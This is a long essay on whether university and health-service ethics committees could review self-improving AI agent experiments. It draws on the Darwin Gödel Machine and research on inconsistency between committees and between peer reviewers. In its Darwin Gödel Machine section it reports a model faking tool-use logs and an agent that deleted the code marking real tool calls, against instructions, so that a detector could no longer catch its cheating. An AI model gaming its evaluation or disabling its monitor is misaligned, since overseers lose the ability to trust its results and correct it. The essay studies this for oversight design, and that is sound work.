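# Expertise, consistency and capture in university committees judging AI risk

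## What review committees do and what a self-improving agent asks of them

A review committee at a university, hospital or health service reads the plan for a study before it starts and decides whether it may go ahead. The committee is meant to protect research participants, such as patients in a drug trial or students who fill in a questionnaire. These committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees (RECs) in Britain and much of Europe.

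University laboratories have recently begun running a very different kind of experiment, on self-improving agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that can act on a computer by itself, and a self-improving agent changes its own code, tools or training and keeps the changes that raise its score on a test. Nobody takes part in these experiments as a patient does in a trial. Any risk falls on outsiders, either the owners of computers the agent could reach or people who later encounter what others build from the published code. Whether a committee meant to protect participants could judge that risk depends partly on how committees behave in practice and partly on what their rules require.

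### From application form to decision

American IRBs work under the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations dating to 1991 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). The rule governs federally supported human-subjects research, meaning research that gathers data from or about living people. An IRB needs at least five members of varying backgrounds, including at least one mainly concerned with science, at least one mainly concerned with something else, and at least one with no other connection to the institution (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but otherwise stays out of the review.

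A researcher submits an application form with the study plan and consent documents. If the study poses no more than minimal risk and belongs to a category on a published federal list, the chair or one experienced member can approve it alone, but only a full meeting can reject it. Riskier studies go to a full meeting from the start. More than half the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and approval needs a majority of those present. The IRB can approve the study, require changes first, or reject it, in which case it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It normally reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that breaks the agreed conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

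Britain's health service RECs follow a similar process. Under the new *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since 28 April, members are volunteers and each committee holds ten full meetings a year. A quorum is five members, including the chair and at least one lay member. The committee must give an initial response within 30 days of a valid application and, if it asks for more information, a final one within 10 days of receiving it. Its opinion can be favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable. Committees used to give a "provisional opinion" when they wanted more information, and one clause of the new document still uses the term. Studies outside health and social care can go to university-run committees, which a British computing laboratory would normally use.

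Research usually needs committee review because it involves people. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual whom the researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. An experiment that uses only software and public test problems has no human subjects, so many agent experiments never reach a committee, though one committee did approve a study of the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers. However, the head of an American federal agency may extend some or all of the Common Rule to research the agency supports that the rule would not otherwise cover, and a British REC may agree to review a study outside its normal scope if the study raises material ethical issues.

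### How much the members have to know

The Common Rule requires an IRB to be "sufficiently qualified through the experience and expertise of its members". Their backgrounds should suit the research that the institution commonly conducts, so a board knows most about the kinds of research it usually reviews. For an unfamiliar kind, the board may, but need not, invite an outside specialist, who has no vote.

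British RECs rely even more on other people's judgment. They may consult specialist referees, who also take no part in the decision. They leave judging the quality of the science to the study's sponsor and its expert reviewers, and they trust what the applicant tells them. The Medical Research Council, a public funder, warns applicants in *Understanding health research* that a committee may have no member who specialises in their field, and advises them to write in lay language. RECs include lay members by design. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs the English committees, reports in *People like you review health and social care research studies* that more than 280 of the over 900 REC members across the service are lay members.

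Canada's rules are stricter. *TCPS 2 (2022)*, from the Panel on Research Ethics, calls for at least two members with enough expertise in the fields and methods the committee covers to understand a project and assess its risks. Outside advisors have no vote in Canada either, and the committee may disregard their advice, but a committee that regularly needs such advice should change its membership.

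Having no expert in a study's subject on the review board matters less than one might think, according to Bruce Gordon, who chairs the IRBs at the University of Nebraska Medical Center and spoke to Kusterbeck (2026) for *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*. Gordon reckons that a board with a specialist for every conceivable topic would have 147 members. Members can read up before the meeting, and a consultant can explain the rest. Whatever the study, the board asks whether the risks are as small as they can be and whether the likely benefit justifies them. With a new technology, including AI, boards tend to ask for extra monitoring until they understand it better.

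That defence is fair for medicine, where even an unfamiliar drug trial has patients, doses and side effects, and a board that has seen a hundred trials knows roughly what can go wrong in the next one. With a self-improving agent, the risk itself is unfamiliar. The board would also have to notice that it needed a consultant and know whom to call, and Gordon concedes that a small board reviewing ten protocols a year might not.

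### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own program. The researchers worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and the company Sakana AI. They released the paper in May 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and it appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used test scores instead.

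The run starts with one agent, which is a language model with fixed weights inside a layer of Python code. The code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. In each round, the outer program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own past test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its own code, which makes a new agent.

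The new agent then takes a test of ten programming tasks, with fifty more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the top-scoring agents get a further 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit a codebase joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a mediocre ancestor sometimes leads to a very good descendant. The outer program discards the rest and the next round begins. The main runs had 80 rounds, and a single run on the benchmark SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agent could not retrain the language model or alter the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues name both as future work.

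The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent had learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting everything, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Self-modification seems to have contributed to these gains, since progress tapered off early when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes.

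As precautions, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with time limits and limited network access. They monitored scores and code changes and recorded every modification in an archive. The agents worked only on coding benchmarks, and nobody used the resulting agents on real software. In the ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues note that the study involved no human subjects or personal data and conclude, correctly under the rules, that "IRB approval was therefore not required".

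The most instructive part of Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* is a side experiment on a language model that pretended to use its tools. In one case, the model wrote a fake log of passed software tests when it had run none, and later relied on that log as if it were real. The researchers asked the system to fix this. They had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a real tool ran, so markers in the model's own prose meant it was faking. In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool output from its text. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. The model kept faking tool use, and the detector could no longer catch it.

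University work in this line continues. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, names the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor, and in July 2026 Cambridge announced another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in *The Red Queen hypothesis*. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. A self-improving agent stalls once it has learned everything its test can measure, so they let the examiner that scores it evolve too. The examiner stays fixed for a stretch, and then a rival may replace it if the rival does better on a set of examples with known answers. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% when the examiner stayed fixed. The ethics statement covers the risk that automated writers could flood peer review and reports no human subjects or personal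 data, but it does not mention self-modification. The Cambridge team plans to release the method and run much larger experiments.

### What a committee would have to find out

If the plan for the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone to a committee, the obvious first question would have been what the agent could reach. The phrase "limited network access" does not specify the limits. The agents ran on commercial models that the researchers reached over the internet, so some connection had to stay open, and somebody's account paid for it. Zhang and colleagues also describe the permitted changes in two ways. Their safety discussion confines the changes to the agent's own Python code, but their ethics statement adds "and evaluation harnesses", a harness being the software that runs and scores the test. This may be loose drafting, since nothing else in their description of the loop has the agent editing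 that software. If the agent could edit it, the scores would mean little. A reader who does not know what a harness is would pass over the phrase.

A reviewer can also ask whether the agent could raise its score without doing the task better. Agent 114 did, and a careful reviewer might have foreseen it from the design. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent because it cheated more often when it could see them. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's own program, which it could edit. Asking before the experiment which parts of the measurement the agent could change would have revealed this flaw. That question is harder to answer for the Red Queen design because the examiner changes too, so a reviewer would have to look at the fixed examples that anchor it. Iacob and colleagues found that one examiner from the older, fixed-test method accepted machine-written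 papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, and they then trained against that bias.

A committee would also want to decide in advance what would be a reason to stop. Drug trials have an equivalent in the Common Rule, which requires, where appropriate, a plan to monitor the data for the safety of subjects. Zhang and colleagues had time limits and monitoring, but neither their safety discussion nor their ethics statement names an event that would have ended the run. If an agent disables a detector against instructions, one could call it a harmless bug in a sandbox, caught because the archive recorded every change, or the kind of behaviour that monitoring is meant to catch and a good reason to pause. Machine learning experts disagree about how dangerous self-improvement research is, so a committee could not rely on them for a settled answer.

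The last issue is the release of the code and what it would enable. The repository for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* is public, and anyone with accounts at two AI companies and some standard software can install it and start the loop with one command. It carries a warning that the code the models write "may still behave destructively". The improvements also carry over to other models. When the researchers switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, so a later user with a stronger model starts from a better position than the experimenters did. But openness also has a benefit, because the team published its logs and outsiders can check what the agents did.

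An American IRB would have trouble considering this last matter, because under the Common Rule it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. That limit is sensible for most human-subjects research, since it keeps boards from vetoing a study because they dislike the policy it might support. But for self-improving agents, it excludes much of what there is to worry about. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiment was never unsafe, but they add that scaled-up versions could be.

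### Five tests of a committee

A committee can do this job badly in several ways, and being good at one part of it is no guarantee of the others.

*Expertise* is the technical knowledge needed to tell whether a described experiment is dangerous and whether its safeguards would work. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, a member needs it to see that the agent can edit the marker code, which should be out of its reach. A committee of conscientious and independent people could lack it entirely.

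Committees could also have the expertise and not use it. *Box-ticking* is review that checks whether forms and statements are complete but doesn't examine the risk itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ethics statement would do very well under such a check because it has paragraphs on safety and misuse, dual use, data licensing, bias and conflicts of interest. It doesn't mention Agent 114, whose story is in an appendix nearly sixty pages later. The British practice of taking information on trust is reasonable for a volunteer committee with 30 days, but it makes box-ticking easier.

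*Capture* occurs when a committee comes to serve those it reviews, its institution or a funder instead of the people it is meant to protect. The HRA's *REC member roles and designations* describes its RECs as entirely independent of sponsors, funders and researchers. The people best able to find the flaw in a plan for a self-improving agent are often those closest to it, and a university that wanted real expertise would probably look for it in its own computing department, among people who share students, machines and grants with the applicants. The conflict-of-interest rule would exclude a co-author from the review but would not remove the university's own interest in a celebrated result. Nothing suggests that any such pressure shaped the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Zhang and colleagues state that sponsors and employers had no influence on the design or the decision to publish.

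The remaining two tests concern the decisions themselves. *Consistency* is how far different committees, or one committee at different times, decide the same case the same way. *Validity* is how far the decisions are right. If twenty committees all return the plan because it involves no human subjects, they are perfectly consistent, but none of them has looked at the risk. If ten instead approve the plan as it stands and ten first require the researchers to move the marker code out of the agent's reach, the committees are very inconsistent, but half of them have caught the risk that mattered.

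Ideally, a study would measure validity, meaning whether committees make the right decisions, but this is very hard because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare them with. No harm is known to have come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a careless plan can also end well, so a single good outcome is weak evidence that approval would have been the right decision. Consistency is much easier to study, because researchers can give the same application to several committees and compare their decisions.

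## What happens when several committees judge the same project

The simplest way to compare two committees is to count how often they reach the same decision on the same application, but the count makes them look better than they are. Committees let most studies through, so two of them could decide by drawing lots and still agree fairly often. Researchers who want to allow for this use *kappa*, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

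kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two committees review the same 100 applications. Each approves 80, and they make the same decision on 76. If their decisions were unrelated, both would approve about 64 applications (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on about 68 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

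| | Committee B approves | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A approves | 68 | 12 |
| Committee A rejects | 12 | 8 |

In the bottom row, Committee B approves 12 of the 20 applications that Committee A rejects. This matters to anyone who relies on a committee to stop a dangerous study.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the decisions are. If both committees had approved only half of the applications and still agreed on 76, kappa would be 0.52, so a low kappa can be partly due to refusals being rare. Kappa also measures only whether the committees agree, not whether their decisions are right.

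### Eighteen applications and three committees

Real committees have produced very similar figures. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) compared how the three health service RECs in one English region reviewed the same 18 applications over a year. One committee took the lead on each application, and the applicant saw only that committee's letter. The other two received the application as an unlabelled dummy among their real ones, though members may sometimes have guessed which were dummies. Each committee could give a favourable opinion, a provisional one (it wanted changes or more information first) or an unfavourable one, or decide that the study lay outside its remit.

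All three committees made the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. Kappa was 0.286, which Angell and colleagues describe as "slight" agreement. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data fit anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly strong agreement. The study also covered only one region, and the committees' own administrator picked the applications.

The published list of all 54 decisions is more informative than the kappa. Forty-two were provisional and only one was favourable, so when committees agreed, they mostly agreed that something had to change. They agreed much less about refusals. Six applications received an unfavourable opinion from at least one committee, but only one received it from all three. One clinical study by an experienced applicant received three different decisions: unfavourable, provisional and outside remit.

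The committees agreed on five of the six studies that only measured outcomes or processes in ordinary care, but on just two of the five that changed patients' care. These numbers are far too small to draw conclusions from, but it would be worrying if committees agreed least about the studies that affect people most.

### Twelve committees and a trial of premature babies

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a better-disguised test, published ten years later. The researchers had designed a real trial to find out whether doctors should stop milk feeds while a premature baby has a blood transfusion. Some doctors worry that feeding during a transfusion can cause a serious gut disease, others think stopping is more dangerous, and British hospitals differ in what they do. With the HRA's help, the researchers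 sent the same application to 12 RECs. The committees had agreed to take part in an exercise of this kind, but their members did not know which application was the test.

The trial used an unusual method, opt-out consent, in which staff would give parents an information sheet and enrol the baby unless the parents objected. Nine committees eventually gave a favourable opinion and three refused, all because of the opt-out. One refused without any correspondence, calling the method "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that opt-out consent is sometimes justified but said, without further explanation, that it was not justified here. Four committees raised no concerns about the method. Another first wrote that it did not seem ethical, but changed its mind after the researchers sent more evidence.

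This is probably the best test of its kind, because the trial was real and the committees could question the researchers as they normally would. But only 27 of the 88 committees the HRA invited agreed to take part. The other 61 gave no reasons, and committees that volunteer for a consistency test may be more careful than those that don't. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicate applications, and the HRA had to make them promise secrecy. The researchers also wanted their trial design to succeed, so they were not neutral judges of who was right about opt-out consent. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

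Gale and colleagues published each committee's response, which makes it possible to take a rough look at expertise. The HRA flags some committees as having special experience of research with children. One of the six flagged committees refused the trial, compared with two of the other six. (The flag is blank for one committee, but only six of the 27 volunteers had it, so that committee presumably did not.)

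The specialists refused half as often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If three refusals were spread at random over twelve committees, the six flagged committees would get one or none half the time. Even if all three refusals had come from committees without the flag, chance alone would produce that result about one time in eleven. No set of twelve verdicts on one trial could have settled whether specialists refuse less often.

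The committees' comments suggest the same difference a little more strongly. Only one flagged committee challenged opt-out consent in principle, compared with four of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight, and sorting comments after reading them tends to exaggerate any pattern.

If the difference is real, it has two possible explanations, and either would produce the same verdicts. Members who know newborn care may realise that hospitals do not normally ask parents about feeding during transfusions, so the trial gives parents more say than usual. That would be expertise. But members who spend their time with researchers in a field may also be more willing to trust them, which is closer to capture.

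### The same verdict for different reasons

Committees that agree on a verdict can still disagree about nearly everything else. For years the HRA has run "shared ethical debates", in which it sends an application that has already been reviewed to around twenty RECs and compares their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises. In one, fifteen committees had reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. In the other, twenty had reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for babies who share their parents' bed. Trace and Kolstoe then analysed the minutes from the trial of premature babies in the same way.

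The researchers grouped the comments in the minutes into themes, such as the limits of confidentiality or the insurance for the trial. A "top theme" is one that more than half of the committees raised, and a committee's score is the share of its themes that were top themes. The highest score in any of the three exercises was 0.6. Every other committee scored below 0.5, so most of the themes it raised were ones that most of the other committees had not raised.

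| Study under review | Committees | Verdicts | Pairs of committees with the same verdict | Mean score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 (0.14–0.44) |
| Safer sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 (0.22–0.44) |
| Feeding during transfusion | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 (0.15–0.60) |

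The share of committee pairs that agreed can be calculated from the verdicts. For the herbal trial, two committees picked at random would have disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, cannot be calculated for these exercises because estimating chance agreement requires several cases, and each exercise had only one.

It was not clear from the minutes why some committees refused the herbal trial while others gave a provisional opinion. In all three exercises, discussions that looked similar on paper could end in different verdicts. The exercise itself may explain part of this, because in the shared debates the committees knew that the application was not live and could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some committees tried too hard as a result, while others had surprisingly little to say. They think the final verdicts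 might well have been different if the committees had spoken to the applicants.

The score measures consistency and should not be mistaken for a measure of quality. In the sleep box exercise, one committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes, plus 24 other points, and scored 0.35. Another raised only 6 of the top themes, plus 13 other points, and scored 0.32. The first committee caught nearly everything its peers thought important but scored only slightly higher, because its other points counted against it. A committee that is alone in spotting a real danger therefore lowers its own score by mentioning it.

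*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) re-examined the 54 letters that the three English committees had written about the same 18 applications. The committees most often raised informed consent, followed by scientific design, but they varied in the problems they identified and the remedies they recommended. The researchers with the trial of premature babies received contradictory advice on their two-page information sheet. One committee wanted it rewritten to make sure it covered everything, and another found it too long.

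By 2007 there were at least 26 published comparisons of committees in Europe and the United States. All reported that committees demanded different changes, but only five reported that some committees had approved a study that others rejected. Trace and Kolstoe, drawing on earlier work that includes Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review, also describe committees as fairly consistent in their verdicts but much less consistent in their reasons.

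A provisional opinion can cover anything from a spelling mistake to a serious danger. Two committees could both return the plan for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving coding agent, with a provisional opinion. This would appear as perfect agreement in a table of verdicts, even though one committee might want the code that detects faked tool use moved out of the agent's reach and the other might want a clearer data licence.

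### An experiment with known flaws

These British studies measured only whether committees agreed, since nobody had established beforehand what was wrong with the applications. An older American experiment, published in 1982, used protocols with known flaws. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three protocols to 32 IRBs at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

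The boards generally objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same deficiencies. Many also accepted the flawed research designs.

The chair of one of the 22 boards objected that judging scientific design is not an IRB's job, and disagreed that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent. If the chair was right about the job, accepting a poor design was not a mistake. British RECs take a similar view today. But the design of a self-improving agent largely determines how dangerous it is, and a committee that considers design outside its job has no reason to ask what the agent can edit.

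### Studies that needed many approvals

Researchers have also learned about inconsistency by accident, when a study at many sites needed approval at each one. Accounts of these approvals are usually weaker evidence than the experiments, because the people who write them have often just been frustrated by the process. But they do show how committees behave when they haven't been asked to take part in a test.

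*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared 16 American IRBs whose hospitals had joined the same trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung injury. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the enrolment of prisoners. Only three of the 16 approved consent forms had all the basic elements that federal rules say they should contain. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four.

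This is one of the few findings here about validity, because comparing a form with a published list takes no special knowledge. If boards let gaps through when the right answer is published, it is hard to be confident in their judgment when it isn't. The sample also probably leaves out the sharpest disagreements, because it would not have included a hospital whose board had refused the trial.

A university computing laboratory would deal with a university committee, and these committees differ even on whether to review a study at all. In 2017 and 2018, Karram Stephenson, Jones and colleagues approached 69 Canadian universities about a low-risk survey of professors that the University of Toronto had already approved, as they report in *What's the protocol?* (2020). Two replied that such a study was outside their mandate. Twenty-two accepted the Toronto approval in place of their own application,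 19 wanted a short form or cover letter as well, and 26 wanted a complete new application. All of these universities follow the same national policy. The process took ten months instead of the roughly three the team had expected.

Of the 45 committee reviews, 15 led to requests for changes. Fourteen of these were about the wording of the consent form and recruitment letter, and the other was for a page at the end thanking people for taking part. One university wanted its own logo on the consent page, although it had not designed the survey. No committee asked to change the survey questions, the recruitment process or the choice of participants. This may be because Toronto had already reviewed the plan and no such changes were needed, or because committees mostly comment on the parts of a study that they have a standard way of checking.

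England looks much the same. A team that wanted to recruit students for a short online survey contacted all 101 of the country's universities. Some asked only for proof of the home university's approval, some offered a fast track, some required a full review, and some refused. Sixty gave clearance. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (2024), a case report from an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities, cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months to multiple applications. These recent records add more evidence about delay than about the quality of decisions.

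### How much inconsistency is acceptable

Some variation between committees is easy to defend because local conditions differ. A committee may know things about its own hospital or students that a distant one does not. A consent form that works in one town may be useless in another where many patients read a different language.

A deeper defence is that ethical judgments depend on values, about which reasonable people differ. Doctors can agree on a standard treatment for stroke because evidence can show which treatment works, but no trial will show whether it is acceptable to enrol babies in a study by default and let parents opt out. If every committee had to give the same answer, there would be little point in having a group deliberate. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* adds that obviously unethical studies are now rare, and spotting them is the least a board should do. Boards mostly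 improve studies that are already basically acceptable, and small groups will naturally suggest different improvements.

Angell and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from disagreement caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest. The distinction is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, because a split vote looks the same whatever caused it.

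Moral disagreement explains the split over the premature babies rather well. Local conditions cannot explain much of it, since all twelve committees had the same application for the same national trial. But neither moral disagreement nor local conditions can justify consent forms with missing elements, or different verdicts when the minutes record similar discussions. So only some of the inconsistency is defensible, and nobody has measured how much. That would take research on the meetings themselves, as Trace and Kolstoe point out, because minutes do not record how a discussion developed or who swayed it.

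American regulations also allow variation. They set the criteria a study must meet but let each board decide how to apply them, as Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health, explains in *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit*. One proposed remedy is to narrow the committees' task to applying written codes uniformly, leaving more abstract ethical problems alone. Trace and Kolstoe agree that this kind of consistency is easier to achieve, but they don't accept that it is a committee's whole job, because new research keeps raising problems that no code anticipated, such as a self-improving agent, which no existing code covers.

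### One committee for all the sites

The more popular remedy is to have a single committee review a study for every site. British health research already works this way. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, advises multi-site trials to use one IRB. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* describes the policy and some of its difficulties, including choosing the board and getting the other institutions to give up their own review. In Canada, universities in Alberta and British Columbia already accept approvals from elsewhere in the same province. University Affairs' *Beyond protection?* (2026), drawing on the experience of more than 600 Canadian researchers, calls for one full review per multi-site study nationwide.

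A single review saves time and spares researchers from contradictory instructions, but it also hides inconsistency between committees without necessarily removing it. Under the normal British procedure, the team behind the trial in premature babies would have applied to one REC. If that had been one of the nine, the team would have concluded that the trial was acceptable, and if it had been one of the three, that it wasn't. The team would not have known that other committees disagreed. Gale and colleagues also think that single approval largely hides the problem in Britain.

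A refused applicant can also try again. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a refusal is unjustified to defend their plan in writing and, if that fails, to submit it to another REC with a detailed justification, which HRA guidance allows. Three of those twelve committees refused, so an applicant who drew two of the twelve at random would have had less than a 5% chance of being refused twice. Resubmission can therefore correct a mistaken refusal, but it can also get a project approved when the committees that refused it were the only ones to see a real problem.

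Central review could improve decisions if the central committee were better than the ones it replaced. The US National Cancer Institute ran a pilot project with a similar aim around 2002, in which an expert national board reviewed cancer trials first and local boards could then approve them quickly. A central body can also build a record of past decisions. The HRA has proposed a formal way to record and share such decisions, and Gale and colleagues want a searchable collection of them.

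But several committees can be more useful than one if they notice different things and somebody combines their comments. The Canadian survey team added each university's requested changes to the same consent form, and Karram Stephenson and colleagues call the result "very robust".

### A hazard without precedents

None of these studies involved a self-improving agent, and the committees had many advantages that they would lack when judging one. The British RECs have training, guidance and a form with ten standard headings, and most had seen hundreds of studies with patients. The herbal trial was arguably the oddest of the three studies that Trace and Kolstoe analysed, and it produced the least overlap in what committees raised and the largest share of refusals. Trace and Kolstoe attribute the low scores to how contentious the trial was. It is only one trial, but it suggests that committees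 disagree more when a study is unusual.

The usual pattern of review relies heavily on consent, but an experiment like the Darwin Gödel Machine has no participants to give it. A committee would be left to judge the experiment's design and the risk to outsiders. Goldman and Katz's boards were weakest at judging design, and under the HRA's ten headings, risk mainly means risk to participants.

Committees might not even agree on whether a project is theirs to judge. In the study by Angell and colleagues, one of the three committees twice ruled an application outside its remit, and both times the other two reviewed it. Most committees would probably decline to review a software project with no human subjects.

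The moral defence of variation is also weaker here, because some disagreements are about facts. People can reasonably differ over how much risk to outsiders is worth taking for a better coding agent. But if two committees disagree about whether the agent has permission to edit the code that monitors it, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can settle the question by checking the agent's permissions.

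A version of Goldman and Katz's experiment would show how often this happens. Researchers could write a plan for a self-improving agent with two or three known faults, such as a detector that the agent can switch off, and send it to a dozen university committees that had agreed to be tested at some point. They could then count how many committees found each fault, which would measure both validity and consistency. They should also keep objections that only one committee raised, since that committee may be the only one that has understood an unfamiliar hazard.

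Inconsistency also does more harm when the risk falls on outsiders. If ten hospitals each need their own board's approval and one board is too lenient, only that hospital's patients bear the risk. With a self-improving agent, one lenient committee may be enough to expose outsiders to the risk, because any laboratory that gets approval can run the experiment and publish the code. Suppose each of ten committees had a three in four chance of refusing a dangerous plan, a much higher refusal rate than in any of the British exercises. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 94%. Adding machine learning specialists to every committee might bring their decisions closer together, but experiments on conference peer review suggest that specialists also disagree a good deal.

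## How far machine learning experts agree with one another

The usual remedy for a committee that lacks expertise is to add experts. To judge a self-improving agent, it would add machine learning researchers, who have tested their own field's judgment unusually well. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice given a sample of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see whether they would reach the same decision.

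### Two expert committees for every paper

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had both groups judge each of these papers independently. The groups disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each group accepted just over 40 papers, but they agreed on only 22 of them.

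In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The reviewers did not know that a second committee existed. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led them to disagree on 35.1%. As in the earlier experiment, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

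| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

The table leaves out 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The 23% figure includes those papers as cases of agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.31. Kappa was 0.286 for the three English health committees in the study by Angell and colleagues. The tasks are too different, and the English figure too imprecise, for a close comparison, but the specialists clearly did not reach high agreement on papers in their own field.

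*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) restates the 2021 result as a balanced accuracy of 0.66. This is the average of two shares, calculated by treating the first committee's decisions as correct. The second committee accepted about half of the papers the first had accepted, and rejected a little over 80% of those the first had rejected. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary accuracy was higher, at 0.73, but a committee that rejected every paper would have scored about the same on that measure.

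Much of this disagreement is harmless. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions and has to choose among many papers of similar quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs what the other committee had written about papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the replies, the chairs called the paper borderline. A committee judging danger has no quota to fill, so it might avoid this kind of disagreement.

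Other splits are more worrying. In some, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for fatal flaws even though a committee of experts had recommended each one. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

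Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would give less than one shared paper on average, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but their agreement was still low. A university that relied on researchers to notice which projects need a closer look would face the same disagreement before any committee met.

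### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to split each reviewer's score into parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. After they removed differences in leniency, the shared part and the personal part contributed almost equally to the variation (1.28 and 1.27). So about half of the remaining variation comes from opinions that the other reviewers do not share. Some of that is taste, since reviewers judge a paper's novelty as well as its correctness, and some may be knowledge that only one reviewer has.

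The shared half may also be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence ran a rough test of validity by checking how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers they could trace, but scores and citations were unrelated among the accepted papers. Citations are a poor measure of merit, but the pattern suggests that reviewers could recognise weak papers much better than they could rank good ones. This is mildly encouraging for a safety committee, whose main job is to pick out the bad cases.

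### A paper with a planted error

A later experiment is closer to what such a committee would do. Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues wrote three versions of a paper, each with one major error in a result presented as a key contribution. They submitted them to a leading AI conference with the organisers' help and collected 79 reviews, according to Shah's slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). The errors were in the main text, where every reviewer should have read them.

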